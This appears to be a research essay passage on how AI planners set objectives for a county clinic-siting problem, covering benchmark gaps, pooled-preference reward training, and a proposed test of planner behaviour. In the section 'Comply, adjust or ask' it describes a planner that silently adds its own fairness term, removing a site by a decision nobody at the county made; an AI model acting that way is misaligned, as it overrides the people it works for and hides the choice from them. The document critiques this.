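A model could get a perfect score on this test and still not ask about the hamlet. The missing facts all come from the original problem, so if that problem had no limit on trips, asking about one would earn no credit, and the judge might even count the question as unnecessary.

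Other work on AI-written optimization has a similar gap. *OptArgus* (2026) describes a system that finds errors in such models, including missing quotas and required shares. It compares the rules in the request with the constraints in the code, so it would not flag a missing quota that the request never mentioned. *OptiMind* (2025) reports that one siting problem in a benchmark required both the lowest cost and the largest coverage. The researchers treated the conflict as a flaw and corrected it by hand. This makes sense for a benchmark that needs a single right answer, but it removes the kind of conflict a real planner should raise with its user.

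Correcting the plan afterwards may not teach the planner what went wrong. *TACIT* (2026) points out that when a user changes a solution, many constraints or a different objective could explain the change. If a county official moves the second site to the hamlet, the reason could be a 10-mile limit, a 15-mile limit or a rule that each hamlet resident counts twice. These would lead to different plans in the next county.

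An AI-written objective can affect people who aren't mentioned in the request. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) used partly synthetic data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends health messages to mothers, to simulate a program in which health workers could phone 210 of 2,100 women a week. A language model wrote several candidate objectives for choosing whom to call, then picked the one that best matched a request such as "Prioritize agents with low income". In one run, this helped women with low incomes but reduced the benefit to highly educated women, who weren't mentioned in the request.

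Verma and colleagues tried to prevent such side effects by asking the language model to avoid them. They also tried replacing the model's final choice with an outside rule that scored every candidate on each goal and picked the one with the highest total.

| Who picked the objective | Goals | Change for the favored groups | Unintended shift among others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Favor the named groups | +6.8% | 0.302 |
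| Language model | Favor them and avoid side effects | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Outside rule | Favor the named groups | +13.1% | 0.316 |
| Outside rule | Favor them and avoid side effects | +15.4% | 0.099 |

The last column measures side effects, meaning how much the pattern of benefits changed for features the request didn't mention, such as education. Asking the language model to avoid side effects barely reduced them and wiped out the gain for the favored groups. The outside rule cut side effects by about two-thirds. It only added up scores, so the improvement came from including side effects in the sum. The language model was an early version of Gemini, and a current model might follow the longer request better.

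### Training on pooled preferences

Some of a model's habits may come from how developers train it. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model to predict which answer a person will prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If $r_k^{+}$ is the score of the answer that person $k$ preferred and $r_k^{-}$ the score of the other, the standard method chooses scores to

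$$\text{minimize} \quad \sum_k \ln\!\left(1 + e^{-(r_k^{+} - r_k^{-})}\right)$$

This is an aggregate objective, because it adds up prediction errors over everyone's comparisons. Suppose 97 of 100 people prefer answer A and three prefer B. The sum is smallest when A's score exceeds B's by ln(97 ÷ 3), or about 3.5 points. A language model that maximizes only this score will then always give answer A.

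Developers usually add a penalty, weighted by β, for moving too far from the original model. If that model was equally likely to give either answer, the trained model favors A over B by odds of $e^{3.5/\beta}$ to 1. At β = 1, it gives B 3% of the time, matching the share of people who prefer B. At β = 0.5, it gives B about once in a thousand answers.

The method doesn't even maximize total welfare in Harsanyi's sense, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. The scores would be the same even if the three people had a great deal at stake and the other 97 had almost nothing.

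In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed an alternative called MaxMin-RLHF, which learns a separate reward model for each group of people with similar preferences. It then trains the language model to make the lowest group's expected reward as high as possible. If everyone gains one point from their preferred answer and nothing from the other, the model gives each answer half the time, and the average gain falls sharply, from 0.97 to 0.50. As with the fair k-median rule, the protection depends on how the developer draws the groups, and three people could easily end up inside a larger one.

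*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) instead adds fairness constraints when the developer trains the reward model, and proves that the resulting fairness carries over to the language model. The method targets demographic bias in preference data, and its effect on where a model would put a clinic is unknown. It is also unclear whether pooled training led the models in these tests to favor totals. They could have learned to do so from textbooks, where most optimization problems maximize or minimize a sum.

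### Comply, adjust or ask

A planner that simply complies gives the county West and East. The county gets what it asked for and can check the result, but the official may never learn about the 20-mile trips.

A planner could instead add a fairness term without being asked. If it squared the distances, for example, East would lose its site because of a decision nobody at the county had made. Even someone who likes that plan should be uneasy about how it was reached. The result would also depend on a number the planner picked, such as the level of inequality aversion. The planner might even pick a kind of fairness that works against the hamlet, as the rare-disease cases suggest.

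Or the planner could show the county both plans, with how many people would travel how far under each, and ask which it prefers. The comparison takes a minute to read, and the choice stays with the people who have the authority to make it. The planner would have to describe the plans carefully, because giving only the averages would steer the official toward East.

Published guidance from AI developers favors asking the user, but doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks them to care about the people their actions affect, as well as the people they talk to. It also asks them to pay attention to unstated goals, raise concerns about a plan and respect the user's final decision. It lists fairness among the values to consider, without specifying its weight. Its factors for judging a harm include the number of people affected, which would make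 harm to a hamlet of 300 count for less. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec told models to consider the intent behind an instruction and to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against those of an unnecessary question.

Asking seems best when someone is available to answer and the answer would change the plan. To check whether it would, a planner can solve the problem twice, once as instructed and once to minimize the longest trip. If the two plans are the same, it has no reason to ask. If they differ and one group does much worse under the instructed plan, it should ask before continuing.

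When nobody is available to ask, as in a job that runs overnight, the planner should follow the instruction and put the 20-mile trips at the top of its report. This is safe only if someone can still change the plan before it takes effect. Asking the official doesn't give the hamlet's residents a say either, so the county would still need to publish its disclosure statement and hear objections.

### A test that would tell them apart

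Researchers could test for these behaviors by giving a planner several versions of the county's request. These should include one where the plans don't conflict and one where the county has already considered the hamlet, because a planner that asks every time isn't showing much judgment.

| Request | A planner that complies | A planner that adds a fairness term | A planner that asks when it matters |
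|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize average travel time | West and East | West and the hamlet | Both plans, with a question |
| The same, but the hamlet is one mile from East | West and East | West and East | West and East, no question |
| The same as the first, but the board says it accepts 20-mile trips for 300 people | West and East | Possibly West and the hamlet | West and East, no question |
| Minimize average travel time, with no trip over 10 miles | West and the hamlet | West and the hamlet | West and the hamlet, no question |

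The last request tests basic instruction-following. If a planner fails it, its other answers would be hard to interpret.

A fairness term could be too weak to change the plan when the hamlet has 300 residents. To detect it, researchers could vary the hamlet's population and see whether the planner moves the site below the break-even population of 555. If the site moves at 200, the planner is counting each mile a hamlet resident travels about 2.8 times (11,100 ÷ 4,000). If the planner writes code, researchers should read that too, since it might contain a limit on trips that none of the requests triggered.

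A question should count only if it identifies the tradeoff. An official who was asked "Do you have any other requirements?" wouldn't learn that the hamlet was about to lose its site, and Ge and colleagues give no credit for such vague questions. Researchers should repeat every request many times, with different place names and services, because a model's answers vary. They should also test both ways of allocating, because a model that asks about the hamlet when it picks the sites itself might leave the hamlet out without comment when it writes code for a solver.
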